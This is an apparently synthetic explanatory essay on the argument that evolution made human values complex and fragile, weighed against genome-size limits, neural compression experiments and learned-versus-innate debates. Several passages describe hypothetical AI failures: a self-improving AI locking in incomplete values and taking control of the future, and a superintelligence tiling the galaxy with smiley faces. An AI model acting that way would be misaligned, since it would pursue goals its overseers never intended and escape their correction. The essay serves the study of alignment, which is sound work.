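# Genome size, lifetime learning and the argument that evolution made human values complex and fragile

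## The original argument: evolved drives, complex values and fragile futures, 1992 to 2011

Complexity of value is the claim that no short description captures human values, meaning the things people care about for their own sake. Fragility of value is the claim that a future shaped by almost all of those values, with one part missing, could lose nearly all its worth. Both claims had a large part in early writing on the risks of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, developed them between 2007 and 2011, mostly in blog posts. He concluded that an AI powerful enough to shape the future would ruin it unless the AI's builders put a great deal of detail about human values into the machine.

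Yudkowsky argued that human values are complex because natural selection gave people many separate drives, and correspondingly many values. Around 2021 and 2022, several writers on online forums about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend) disputed this. They argued that the human genome is too small to specify most of what people care about, and that it cannot refer to concepts a brain acquires only after birth. On their view, evolution supplied only a fairly simple set of rewards and reflexes, and people learn most of their values within a lifetime. Whether this weakens the original argument depends on which of its premises rely on the evolutionary explanation.

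### Genes, brains and rewards

A genome is an organism's complete DNA. DNA is a long double strand measured in base pairs. Each pair is one of four chemical letters matched with its partner on the opposite strand. The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Some stretches contain instructions for making proteins, and others control when and where cells make them. A brain grows as cells with the same DNA divide, signal to one another and specialise, without the genome containing a drawing of the body.

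Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. They pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses, and much of learning consists of synapses growing stronger or weaker with experience. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles much of perception, language and planning. The hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and sexual behaviour. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heartbeat and many reflexes.

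In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things, receives scores, and shifts towards whatever brought higher scores. The reward function is the rule that assigns the scores. It gives a number r = R(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the agent looks for behaviour that maximises the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Programmers write the reward function of an AI system, while an animal's is innate. An agent can come to want things that are not part of its reward function. For example, a rat that gets food for pressing a lever may come to seek out the lever, though its innate reward function contains nothing about levers.

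### Evolved modularity

The evolutionary half of the argument has its academic roots in "The Psychological Foundations of Culture" (1992), a chapter by the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. They rejected the view, which they thought most social scientists took for granted, that the mind begins as a general-purpose learning device and culture supplies its contents. They argued that such a device would fail because it would face far too many possible courses of action to try them out (with a hundred options at each step, five steps allow ten billion sequences). It would also lack a usable signal of success. What counts as doing well differs between finding food, choosing a mate and caring for kin, and an act's effect on the number of one's descendants shows up generations later, after the learner has died. They concluded that selection, which does act on such effects,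 must have equipped the mind with many specialised mechanisms, each shaped for one kind of problem, a view known as evolved modularity.

The chapter makes two further points that recur in the later debate. First, organisms carry out their adaptations rather than pursue fitness as a goal, so a mechanism keeps operating even where it no longer helps reproduction. Second, complex mental machinery must be much the same in everyone, because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in each generation and a mechanism that depends on many genes works reliably only if nearly everyone carries them. Yudkowsky drew on both points and could therefore write about *human* values as if they were one object.

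### One criterion, many drives

Selection favours genes by a single measure, inclusive fitness. The psychologists McCullough and Pedersen define it as a gene's direct benefits to its carrier's reproduction plus its indirect benefits to the reproduction of others who share the gene. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why people do not care about inclusive fitness itself. Nobody had even formulated the idea before the twentieth century, and people happily use contraception.

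He argued that a creature that cared only about reproducing is possible in principle. It would not need to feel hunger, because it would eat knowing that starvation prevents reproduction. It would give up sweets as soon as they began to harm its chances of reproducing.

He gives two reasons why evolution did not produce such creatures. It cannot redesign a working system from scratch, and animals learned by reinforcement for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. They could not foresee winter and eat in order to survive it, but selection could favour brains that found fatty food rewarding. Such a reward is only loosely tied to reproduction, through a long chain of causes, but it affects behaviour closely. If an apple tastes good, the brain only has to work out how to get more apples. When our ancestors acquired more general powers of reasoning, they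 used them to get what their brains already found rewarding.

The result was a long list of separate rewards, for eating, building nests, driving off rivals, helping siblings, discovering truths, forming alliances, arguing persuasively and having sex. Yudkowsky wrote that "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire." A utility function is a rule that ranks outcomes by how good they are. People now pursue these rewards whether or not doing so helps them reproduce, which is why they buy chocolate and recordings of Bach.

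Yudkowsky accepted that adult desires are partly learned. In his account, the reward for fatty food is innate, but the animal has to learn which prey tastes best. His list of things people value ranges from sweetness, which receptors on the tongue detect, to the discovery of important truths, which no sense organ detects. He did not explain how DNA could build a reward for something that no sense organ detects. This omission attracted little notice at the time, but it became the main target of the 2022 challenge.

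### Values that do not compress

Complexity has a technical sense here. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

U is some fixed programming language, p is a program in it, and |p| is the program's length in bits. A string of a million zeros has a low K because one line of code can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the object.

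*Complexity of value*, an encyclopaedia entry on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's posts, says that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that they have no short description, and that an AI with randomly chosen goals therefore has almost no chance of sharing them. The entry accepts that some of what people do can be described compactly, since the wish to survive explains countless smaller aims, but people want more than survival. The usual example is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. These do not seem to reduce to one another, and the entry claims that nobody could encode the list in one page of Python code.

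None of this proves that human values have no short description. Anyone can show that a short description exists by writing one, but there is no general method for showing that none exists, so the thesis rests on the failure of the short descriptions people have tried. The evolutionary story doesn't settle the matter either. Even if evolution left people with a thousand drives, someone might decide after long reflection that only pleasure matters. LessWrong grants that the question depends on metaethics, the theory of what moral claims are about, and relies on the more modest argument that Frankena's list has many entries and that single words on it look hard to define in code. The difficulty of definition applies even to a hedonist, who would still have to define pleasure for the machine.

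Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a story, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), in which a man has a device that resets time until the outcome he has specified comes about. His mother is in a burning building, and he specifies her distance from its centre but not that she should be alive. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air, a long way from the building. A popular retelling, *Value is complex and fragile*, shows that adding conditions to the wish raises further questions (whether a frozen head is a person, what a chimpanzee is worth) and concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes a whole system of human values. It adds that the brain is finite, so some finite set of statements would describe how it judges, a qualification that matters for any argument based on size.

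Yudkowsky (2011) presented the case to an academic audience in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, the six-page conference version of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. "Friendly AI" was his term for a self-improving AI with reliably good effects, and he argued against the belief that some simple design would produce one. His main example was a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, which he had already criticised in *Magical Categories* (2008). Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their innate emotional values.

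Yudkowsky predicted that a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any person, and that no molecular picture would fool it. They disagreed about whether the training examples would lead it to the right rule. Countless rules give the same answer for every photograph of a smiling person but different answers for objects that nobody photographed. Yudkowsky saw nothing in the photographs to favour the rule that people have in mind, while Hibbard expected a better learner to find it. The category's complexity alone does not show who was right, since learners often pick up complicated categories.

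Yudkowsky also did not want programmers to write out human values by hand. The paper recommends that an AI learn its values from people in detail, as a basis for further reflection. *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) had already argued that the builders should have the machine work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than give it ideas they happen to like, such as libertarianism or making people happy. Such an instruction can be far shorter than what it refers to, just as "copy that book" is shorter than the book, but the builders then face the difficulty of making sure the machine correctly identifies what the instruction refers to.

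### A future without boredom

The main statement of the second claim is *Value is Fragile*, which Yudkowsky posted on 29 January 2009. He wrote that the future "will contain almost nothing of worth" if the goals that shape it do not inherit human morals in reliable detail. His main example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over. Such a mind would find the single best experience available and replay it until the end of time.

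Yudkowsky also described a mind that values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Another mind values everything except conscious experience, and makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. He was unsure whether this second case is possible. He accepted that losing some parts of human values would not ruin everything, but argued that there is more than one part whose loss would.

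One objection is that an intelligent machine would develop boredom by itself, since novelty is useful. Yudkowsky answers with a standard problem in machine learning, the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting the best one found so far. He argues that most goal-directed systems would explore only while it was useful, then repeat the best option indefinitely. On this view, the human desire for a steady supply of novelty for its own sake is one peculiar algorithm that evolution happened to produce. This is a good reply for a mind without rivals, but it is weaker when a mind has to compete. Parrots, dogs and people suffer from monotony and sea urchins apparently do not, which suggests that boredom goes with having to learn in a changing environment. Something like boredom might therefore persist if many AIs had to keep adapting to one another.

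Yudkowsky expected no such rivalry. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described an AI that improves itself haphazardly, its values drifting until it becomes clever enough to guarantee that further changes will leave them fixed. He allowed that this might take two years instead of a week. Either way, anything missing from the values at that point would stay missing, which is why he considered an omission so serious.

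### The premises

Yudkowsky never set the argument out in numbered form, but the texts support the following reconstruction.

1. Selection judged genes by one measure, inclusive fitness, and left human brains with many separate inborn rewards instead of a desire for fitness. This premise needs innateness, since it is about what the genome supplies.
2. Human values are many and varied because those inborn rewards are. Innateness is needed here too: the variety has to come from the genome and not mainly from experience.
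3. No short description captures human values. For this, values need only be complicated. Upbringing and culture would do as a source just as well as genes.
4. An intelligent system can have almost any goals, so an AI will have human values only if its makers transfer them in detail. The first half is a claim about AI; the second needs values to be complicated, wherever they come from.
5. A self-improving AI will come to control the future and will keep whatever values it then has. This is a claim about AI alone.
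6. Human values have several parts such that a future shaped by all the rest, without that one, would lose nearly all its worth. This premise concerns the effect of leaving something out, and it requires neither innateness nor great length.

Premises 3 to 6 imply that a future without a detailed transfer of human values will very probably be worth almost nothing. Premises 1 and 2 explain why 3 should be true, but the conclusion does not depend on them, because a reader who rejects them can still accept 3 on the basis of Frankena's list. They do, however, implicitly give some support to 4. If the detail in human values took millions of years of selection to produce, engineers have little hope of reproducing it by accident. But if a modest set of rewards and an ordinary childhood are enough to produce it, the transfer might be easier than it looked, even though the finished values would be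 just as complex.

### Why complexity and fragility are separate claims

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) lists complexity and fragility as two separate theses, and it illustrates fragility with the example of dialling a telephone number. Getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect the caller to somebody 90 per cent similar to the person they wanted. The comparison works, and it also shows that fragility has little to do with length. A ten-digit number holds only about 33 bits of information, yet one wrong digit ruins it. A large digital photograph holds millions of bits, and a viewer will not notice if a few hundred pixels are wrong.

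How fragile value is depends on how its components combine. Suppose the worth of a future depends on several components, each scored from 0 to 1. If worth is their average, and there are a hundred components all at 1, losing one leaves 99 per cent of the worth. If worth is their product, losing any one component reduces it to zero, however many there are. Values are complex if they have many components, but those components could combine by either rule. Yudkowsky tries to show that human values behave more like the product by describing, in his boredom case, a future he expects readers to recoil from.

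Yudkowsky's own writing includes the case where values are short to describe but still fragile. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that if an exact specification of worthwhile happiness were only 1,000 bytes long, about the size of a longish paragraph, the value of what the AI creates would still fall off rapidly as the specification mutated. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), which Yudkowsky posted eleven days before *Value is Fragile*, names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities of which losing any one would remove most of the future's expected value. It adds that an alien species with just these few might be one we would want as friends. Yudkowsky called the exercise a fool's errand because human nature is so complicated. Still, if three qualities go that far towards making a mind acceptable,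 much of what matters might fit on a short list that has to be right.

The two claims reinforce each other. If each of a hundred parts independently has a 99 per cent chance of surviving intact, the chance that all of them do is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Complexity increases the number of possible errors, and fragility determines how much damage each one does. An opponent can therefore weaken the argument by disputing either claim, but refuting one does not refute the other.

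The fragility claim is also weak because it is unclear what "slightly wrong" means. Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher whose objection Carlsmith reports, observed that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific changes that delete a whole dimension of value. Imagining a machine without boredom tells us little about one whose boredom is slightly too strong or too weak. There is also no agreed way to measure how much two value systems differ. Two that sound similar when described in English may be very different in the terms a machine uses.

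The closest thing to a general argument that Carlsmith knows of starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Two goals may agree closely in ordinary situations, but an extreme optimiser searches a far larger space for the arrangement that scores highest on its own goal. If the agreement breaks down in that larger space, the arrangement it finds is no better by the other goal than one picked at random. Carlsmith does not regard this as airtight, because it depends on when and why the agreement breaks down. Applied without limits, the argument would also count against some people's values. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine, and by the standard of *Value is Fragile* their ideal futures are worthless.

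## How much the genome can hold, and what its size does and does not prove

The first two premises of Yudkowsky's argument require the genome to supply many separate rewards, and the number of DNA letters sets a rough upper limit on what it can supply. People who think most values are learned often start from this limit. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, far too many for the genome to list. Hardly anyone disputes the arithmetic, but some scientists have concluded from it that experience builds most of the mind, and others that most animal behaviour is innate.

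### How much DNA there is, and how much of it matters

The gapless version published in *The complete sequence of a human genome* has 3,054,815,472 base pairs, which writers usually round to 3.1 billion. Each pair is one of four possibilities, so it takes two bits to record. The science writer Dynomight, in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, sets out the obvious calculation before adding several complications:

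3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits ≈ 775 megabytes

People carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent. The copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information.

The genome can hold at most about 775 megabytes, but much of it seems to do nothing for the organism. Biologists estimate the useful share by looking for DNA that has resisted change. Mutations occur throughout the genome, but selection tends to remove the harmful ones, so stretches where changes do harm stay similar in related species for millions of years. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, compared pairs of mammal genomes and measured the distances between places where letters had been deleted or inserted. If such changes were harmless everywhere, long stretches without any would be rare, and a formula predicts how rare. The surplus of long intact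 stretches over that prediction shows how much DNA selection protects.

Rands and colleagues estimated that 8.2 per cent of the human genome is functional, with a range from 7.1 to 9.2. That is about 254 million base pairs, or 64 megabytes. The estimate depends heavily on how function is defined. If any sign of biochemical activity counts, about 80 per cent of the genome qualifies, but Rands and colleagues object that the answer then depends on which experiments people happen to run. In *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (2023), Chris Ponting, one of those colleagues, describes a newer estimate, based on 240 mammal species, of at least 332 million base pairs, or 83 megabytes. That is about a third more than the earlier figure. Either amount has to serve the whole body, including the liver and the immune system, so only part of it can concern the brain.

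Yudkowsky had tried to derive the useful amount from theory in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, posted on 4 November 2007. Copying DNA introduces about one error per 10⁸ bases in each generation. A harmful error leaves the population only when somebody who carries it dies or fails to reproduce, and a mild one spreads further before it disappears. On average, therefore, each harmful mutation leads to one death or failure to reproduce, however mild it is. Yudkowsky inferred that every useful base needs about the same amount of selection to keep it intact. He put the selection available to mammals at roughly one bit per generation, enough to eliminate half the possibilities. That would maintain at most 10⁸ useful bases. Each base holds two bits, so the meaningful part of a human genome would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

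Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check the calculation, but the results did not match. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information a genome could support grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Yudkowsky then added a note advising readers not to cite his figure. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, a later summary by Yudkowsky and others, explains that the calculation was flawed because one death can remove many mutations, even if removing a mutation always requires a death.

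Suppose that individuals carry N harmful mutations on average. Some carry more by chance and some fewer, with a spread of about √N. If the worse half leave no offspring, the average falls by roughly √N in one generation. A genome with L useful bases and an error rate μ per base gains μL new mutations in each generation, so gains and losses balance when

μL ≈ √N

N cannot be larger than L, so selection could maintain up to about L = 1/μ² bases. With μ at 10⁻⁸, this is 10¹⁶, millions of times the length of the human genome. No real population achieves the random mating and perfect elimination that the formula assumes, so 10¹⁶ is not a realistic limit either. But the calculation does show that the 25-megabyte limit doesn't follow from the premises. The measurements are also evidence against that limit, since Rands and colleagues found about two and a half times as much protected DNA as it allows.

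In the comments, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection, that selection may have chosen only a few bits of a genome directly, while many more bases are useful because of how they interact with those few. Yudkowsky replied that copying errors degrade every working base, whatever its origin. He added that a brain grows more complex once it is exposed to the environment, but its core learning algorithms still have to fit in the genome. So in the same year as *Thou Art Godshatter*, he already thought of the brain as a compact design that experience fills in.

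### Listing every connection

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculated how much information a complete list of the brain's wiring would need. The list has to identify each synapse's target neuron among all the neurons in the brain, and identifying one item out of n takes log₂ n bits. With 100 billion neurons, that is 36.5 bits per synapse, which Zador rounded up to 37.

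The number of neurons is less certain than textbooks suggest. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that it could lie anywhere between 61 and 99 billion. A logarithm hardly notices such differences, and the cost per synapse stays close to 36 bits across the whole range:

10¹⁴ synapses × 36 bits = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits ≈ 450 terabytes

The list is about 580,000 times the capacity of the genome, or 600,000 times using Zador's figure of 37 bits. Zador wrote that the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small, which slightly overstates the gap for the whole genome. It understates the gap for the 64 megabytes under selection, because the list is about seven million times larger than that.

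A genome can hold a full list of connections for a small enough nervous system. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Listing the synapses at nine bits each, enough to pick out one of 302 neurons, would take about eight kilobytes, and the worm's genome can hold 25 megabytes. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

A mammal's DNA cannot specify each synapse individually, but that does not prove that experience supplies all the missing detail. A growing brain can apply one rule in millions of places, and chance events during growth settle many details that neither genes nor experience determine. Two genetically identical animals in identical cages would still differ in their fine wiring.

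### The gene shortage

The mismatch was already a standard argument against innate knowledge in the 1990s. The cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman and five colleagues used it in *Rethinking Innateness* (1996). They thought genes rarely install particular pieces of knowledge by setting the strengths of individual synapses in the cortex, partly because the genome is too small and partly because one region of cortex can often take over the work of another. But they accepted that genes could fix the types of neurons, the broad layout of the brain and the timing of its growth. Given these constraints, children in ordinary surroundings might all learn much the same things.

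The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in *Human Natures* (2000) that humans have too few genes for them to dictate much of human behaviour in detail, a problem he called a gene shortage. He compared about 100,000 genes, the usual estimate at the time, with at least 100 trillion synapses, which is at least a billion synapses per gene. In February 2001, two rival teams published drafts of the human genome that put the number of genes at around 30,000. Craig Venter, who led the commercial team, told a newspaper that this was too few for biological determinism to be right. The count has since fallen further, and *The complete sequence of a human genome* lists 19,969 genes that probably code for proteins.

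Steven Pinker, a psychologist and defender of evolved modularity, answered in *The Blank Slate* (2002) that the number of genes is a poor measure of what they can build. The roundworm has about a thousand cells and some 18,000 genes. If the number of genes measured complexity, a person would be less than twice as complex as a worm. Genes also work in combination, since the product of one can switch others on or off, and twenty such switches allow about a million settings.

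Gary Marcus, another psychologist, described the mechanism in more detail in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004). He compared a gene to an if-then rule in a computer program, under which a cell makes a particular protein if certain other proteins are present. Every cell contains the same rules, but the proteins present differ from place to place in the embryo, and a single rule can produce the same arrangement in a million places. A short program can therefore build a large structure, much as a small compressed file expands into a large picture.

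These replies to Ehrlich and Venter are convincing. Counting genes also leaves out most of the useful DNA. Barely 2 per cent of the genome codes for proteins, but natural selection preserves 8 per cent or more. Much of the preserved DNA that doesn't code for proteins probably regulates the genes.

But Marcus's comparison with a program has limits, because a megabyte of DNA is not exactly equivalent to a megabyte of code. According to Quanta Magazine's 2026 explainer *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*, the same regulatory protein can activate a gene in one type of cell and suppress it in another, depending on which other proteins are nearby, how the DNA is folded and what signals reach the cell from outside.

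The replies also have a more serious gap. They show that short programs can build large structures, but not that they can build ones with a particular skill or desire. For example, a rule that connects every neuron to its four nearest neighbours can wire a brain of any size, but such a brain would not be able to do much.

### From the same shortage to innate behaviour

Zador accepts the shortage but still argues that innate behaviour is important. He starts from how quickly young animals become competent. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Artificial neural networks consist of simple units joined by connections, and training adjusts each connection's weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. One network for answering questions about pictures needed more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every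 second for months to get as many. Zador doubts that even a far better learning method could explain what young animals can do, because they have had so little time to learn.

Some of his evidence directly separates the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Two related species of deer mice dig different burrows, one with long tunnels and the other with short ones. When mothers of one species raise pups of the other, the pups grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Mice also react defensively to a shape that looms overhead, which may protect them from birds of prey.

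He also argues that natural selection favours inborn ability. If two species end up equally capable, but one has 98 per cent of its adult ability at birth while the other has 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest, more of the first species will survive the month, and it will also breed sooner. Learning helps when the surroundings change too fast for selection to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can have an inborn tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

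The genome passes useful brain wiring from parent to offspring, but it cannot list every connection. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. He thinks it forces evolution to find general rules, which may work better in new situations than an exact copy of the wiring would. He points out that the marbled lungfish's genome is more than forty times as large as ours. Since genomes can be so much bigger, the small size of the human one may be an advantage.

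The size of the genome matters little to this argument. Zador's case for innate behaviour rests on evidence from newborn animals and foster mothers, and it would be just as strong if the genome were a thousand times larger. The genome's limited capacity shows only that innate behaviour has to come from rules. Elman and his colleagues had also relied on the adaptability of the cortex, in addition to the arithmetic about genome size.

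Zador's conclusion also applies less to people than to spiders. He calls humans an outlier, and in Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Why AI needs a genome* he estimates that they spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals do. Many of his examples combine innate structure with learning. Rats are born with a tendency to form cells that respond to particular places. A map made up of these cells appears when a pup first explores outside the nest, but its contents depend on where the rat has been. Human values could likewise have an innate frame and learned contents.

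### A small network that writes a large one

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador and three colleagues later tested whether specific abilities can pass through a bottleneck. They used two artificial networks, a large one to perform a task and a small one to act as its genome. Each unit in the large network had a binary label. The small network took the labels of two units and produced the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair set all the weights in the large network. The labels represent the molecules on a neuron's surface that help growing fibres find their targets.

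In the first test, the large network had to recognise handwritten digits using 636,010 adjustable numbers, or weights. The team started it with random weights and trained it on 10,000 images. They then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights, which it could do only roughly, and used its output as the large network's new starting point. They repeated this 500 times, until they had weights that recognised digits well and that the small network could reproduce.

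A small network of 1,973 numbers generated the weights of a digit recogniser that had 322 times as many. The recogniser was right 94 per cent of the time before any training of its own, compared with 98 per cent for a fully trained network and 10 per cent for guessing. With only 613 numbers in the small network, a compression of 1,038 times, the untrained recogniser still got 79 per cent right. Shuffling the generated weights reduced performance to chance, so the ability depended on how the weights were arranged, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak ones.

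The method also worked on harder problems. On colour photographs in ten categories, such as cats and aeroplanes, a network compressed 92-fold scored 76 per cent before training, against 89 per cent for a fully trained one. In the video game BeamRider, even a network compressed about 3,500-fold played nearly perfectly from the first game on.

The inherited weights started the photograph network higher on the same learning curve as a network with random weights, but did not make it learn faster. When the team trained the digit network on pictures of clothing, it learned somewhat more slowly than one with random weights, as though it had to unlearn the digits first. Other kinds of inherited wiring may help more. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory describes a simulated worm with about two dozen neurons, wired like *C. elegans*, that took much less time to learn to swim than one without the built-in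 wiring.

Shuvaev and colleagues say that their method is not a model of real evolution. The small network learns from weights that the large one acquired through training, as if parents could pass on what they had learned. Their best compression is also far below the 600,000-fold compression that a human brain would need. They argue that this gap may matter less than it seems, because the smallest workable genome in their scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. They did not test the scheme on a network close to the size of a brain.

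Even so, the experiment provides evidence, which the replies to the gene shortage lacked, that a genome could specify quite particular responses to what an animal sees. The shapes of the ten digits are arbitrary, and no simple repeating pattern of connections contains them, yet a few hundred numbers were enough to build a fair ability to tell them apart into the network. The evidence is weaker for responses to ideas, because each pixel had the same place in every copy of the network, whereas a learned concept may sit in different neurons in different people. Alex Turner based a separate argument on this difficulty in July 2022.

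### Program length and the source of the detail

The size argument came up again in an October 2022 LessWrong discussion about how far genes shape human values. One participant wrote that the genome's three billion base pairs limit the information it can contribute, so most of the brain must be learned from scratch. Another replied that this seemed invalid, because a program of a few gigabytes can produce far more than a few gigabytes of meaningful output, although the output's Kolmogorov complexity will not be much greater than the program's length.

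The second writer was right about size. The restriction about Kolmogorov complexity matters just as much, however, and it leaves the first writer with part of a case. A complete program for producing an adult brain would need the genome, a description of the cell that reads it, a record of the chance events during growth and a record of the person's experience. So

K(brain) ≤ genome + cell + chance + experience + a constant

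where each term on the right is a length in bits. If chance and experience contributed nothing, a brain of 100 trillion synapses would be no more complex in this sense than the genome and the cell together. If an adult brain is much more complex than that, the extra information must have come from chance or experience.

The inequality does not show how much came from each source. Much of a brain's fine detail may be random, like the exact branching of a tree, and may make no difference to what its owner thinks or wants. The number of bits also doesn't measure their importance. A single bit could determine whether sweetness feels good or bad, and that would affect a life more than the positions of a million synapses.

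Jacob Cannell, who had argued since 2015 that the brain is a universal learning machine, made the strongest version of the comparison. He wrote that the adult cortex and cerebellum have on the order of 10¹⁵ bits of synaptic capacity, against about 10⁹ bits in the genome, so it is "simply a physical fact" that most cognitive complexity is learned. Both numbers are reasonable as rough estimates, but the first is a capacity, like the genome's 775 megabytes, and doesn't show how much information the brain actually holds. A thirty-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so filling 10¹⁵ bits by learning alone would require storing about a million bits every second, awake or asleep. That may not be impossible, but it needs separate evidence.

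The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, who had started the discussion, replied that nobody believes the genome specifies every synapse, just as nobody believes it specifies the position of every cell in the heart. He also questioned what should count as learning. Genes can depend on anything reliably present in the environment. Lungs need oxygen and normal air pressure to grow properly, but it would be odd to say that they learn their structure from the atmosphere. Similarly, if every child encounters solid objects that fall when dropped, part of the mind's design can depend on that experience and still turn out the same each time. Information from outside the genome may therefore contribute to a highly predictable outcome that selection has shaped.

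A short genome still sets some limit on the design it can specify. In the comments on another LessWrong post, *mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, a reader suggested that DNA is more like the seed of a computer-generated world than a full description of the organism, and that most of the complexity is in the machinery that interprets it. Someone replied that such a process cannot create useful design out of nothing. If a particular arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, a person trying random seeds would need to try about 2¹⁰⁰ of them to find one that produced it.

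The reply seems right. A genome of n bits can distinguish at most 2ⁿ outcomes, and proteins fold the same way in mice as in people, so folding cannot explain what is distinctive about human desires. An innate design can be enormous when written out synapse by synapse, but the part that selection had to get right must have a short description.

### A thousand drives in a megabyte

For values, the relevant question is how long that description would be. Steven Byrnes, whose division of the brain into learned and innate parts became central to the debate, guessed in the same October discussion that the innate reward circuitry would take perhaps thousands of lines of informal code to describe, and everything an adult likes or wants perhaps millions or billions. His examples of such likings were a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani, and he remarked that there are obviously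 not 5,000 genes for 5,000 likings.

A billion lines at 50 bytes each take up 50 gigabytes, more than sixty times the capacity of the genome. If Byrnes's upper figure is right, and the list can't be made much shorter, most of those likings cannot be innate. So the size of the genome counts against innateness when "values" means every particular thing a person has come to like. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on a long list of general drives, such as hunger, curiosity, parental love and the desire for allies, and he never claimed that affection for a particular river is in the DNA.

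Take his phrase about a thousand shards of desire literally, and allow a whole kilobyte for each:

1,000 drives × 1 kilobyte = 1 megabyte

A kilobyte corresponds to 4,000 base pairs, so the thousand drives need four million base pairs, or one megabyte. That is about 0.13 per cent of the genome and 1.6 per cent of the 64 megabytes under selection. It would also have fitted within the 25-megabyte limit that Yudkowsky abandoned. A kilobyte is not obviously too little for one drive. The smallest digit recogniser came from 613 numbers, which would need about 1.2 kilobytes at 16 bits each, although the experiment did not test how far the numbers could be rounded.

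The LessWrong entry on complexity of value denied that anyone could fit human values on one page of Python. A megabyte, at 3,000 characters a page, would fill more than 300 pages. Human values could therefore be complex in the entry's sense and wholly innate, yet take up only a tiny fraction of the genome, so the size of the genome alone cannot show that they are learned.

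## A learned cortex and an innate steering system, 2015 to early 2022

Since the size of the genome cannot show which values people learn, the case for learning has to rest on how the brain works. Some parts of the brain might be able to do something useful from the start, while others have to learn everything they do. Jacob Cannell argued for a version of this in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), seven years before he compared the bits in the genome with those in the cortex. He observed that LessWrong's founding essays, most of them by Yudkowsky, relied heavily on Tooby and Cosmides's theory of evolved modularity, and defended almost the opposite view.

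### A universal learner

Cannell proposed that people learn all their significant mental algorithms, including those for recognising faces, planning and using language. In his view, a newborn's brain is mostly empty storage. The genome supplies only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial layout of the brain, and a small library of simple circuits, which he compared to a computer's operating system.

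Cannell accepted that there is selection pressure for innate skills. But copying each extra bit of DNA takes energy, and evolution is exponentially more likely to find a short design than a long one. He thought these considerations strongly favoured learning, though he admitted they are hard to quantify. His point about growth is more solid. Large areas of the brain grow by repeating simple patterns, so an area's size is a poor guide to the length of its genetic instructions. The main visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, and Cannell saw no reason to think it needs longer instructions than any other module.

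He also cited experiments in which one area of cortex took over another's function, and the recent success of artificial networks that start from random weights.

Cannell's scheme includes some simple innate values. He said that infants are born with taste detectors and a basic liking for some tastes over others, and that feedback from digestion and general health refines those likings until an adult may enjoy bitter coffee or beer. He thought fear developed in the same way. He overstated his case when he claimed that infant emotions amount to a single scale from happy to sad, and after a reader objected, he agreed that surprise and fear also appear early.

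His most striking claim was that 99.999 per cent of the adult mind, measured in bits, is "a cultural/memetic construct". Bits do not measure importance, and "cultural" is the wrong word for much of what a brain learns. For example, a baby does not learn how to move its own arm from its culture.

One reader asked why the same areas do the same jobs in nearly everybody if the cortex is a general learner. Cannell suggested that location explains much of this, since the visual area is the one nearest to the incoming signals from the eyes. Another reader pointed out that the way a piece of cortex "learns" to see has little to do with teaching, because no teacher could persuade it to do otherwise. Values may be similar, since a desire could be learned and still resist all later argument.

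### Instincts for a general-purpose cortex

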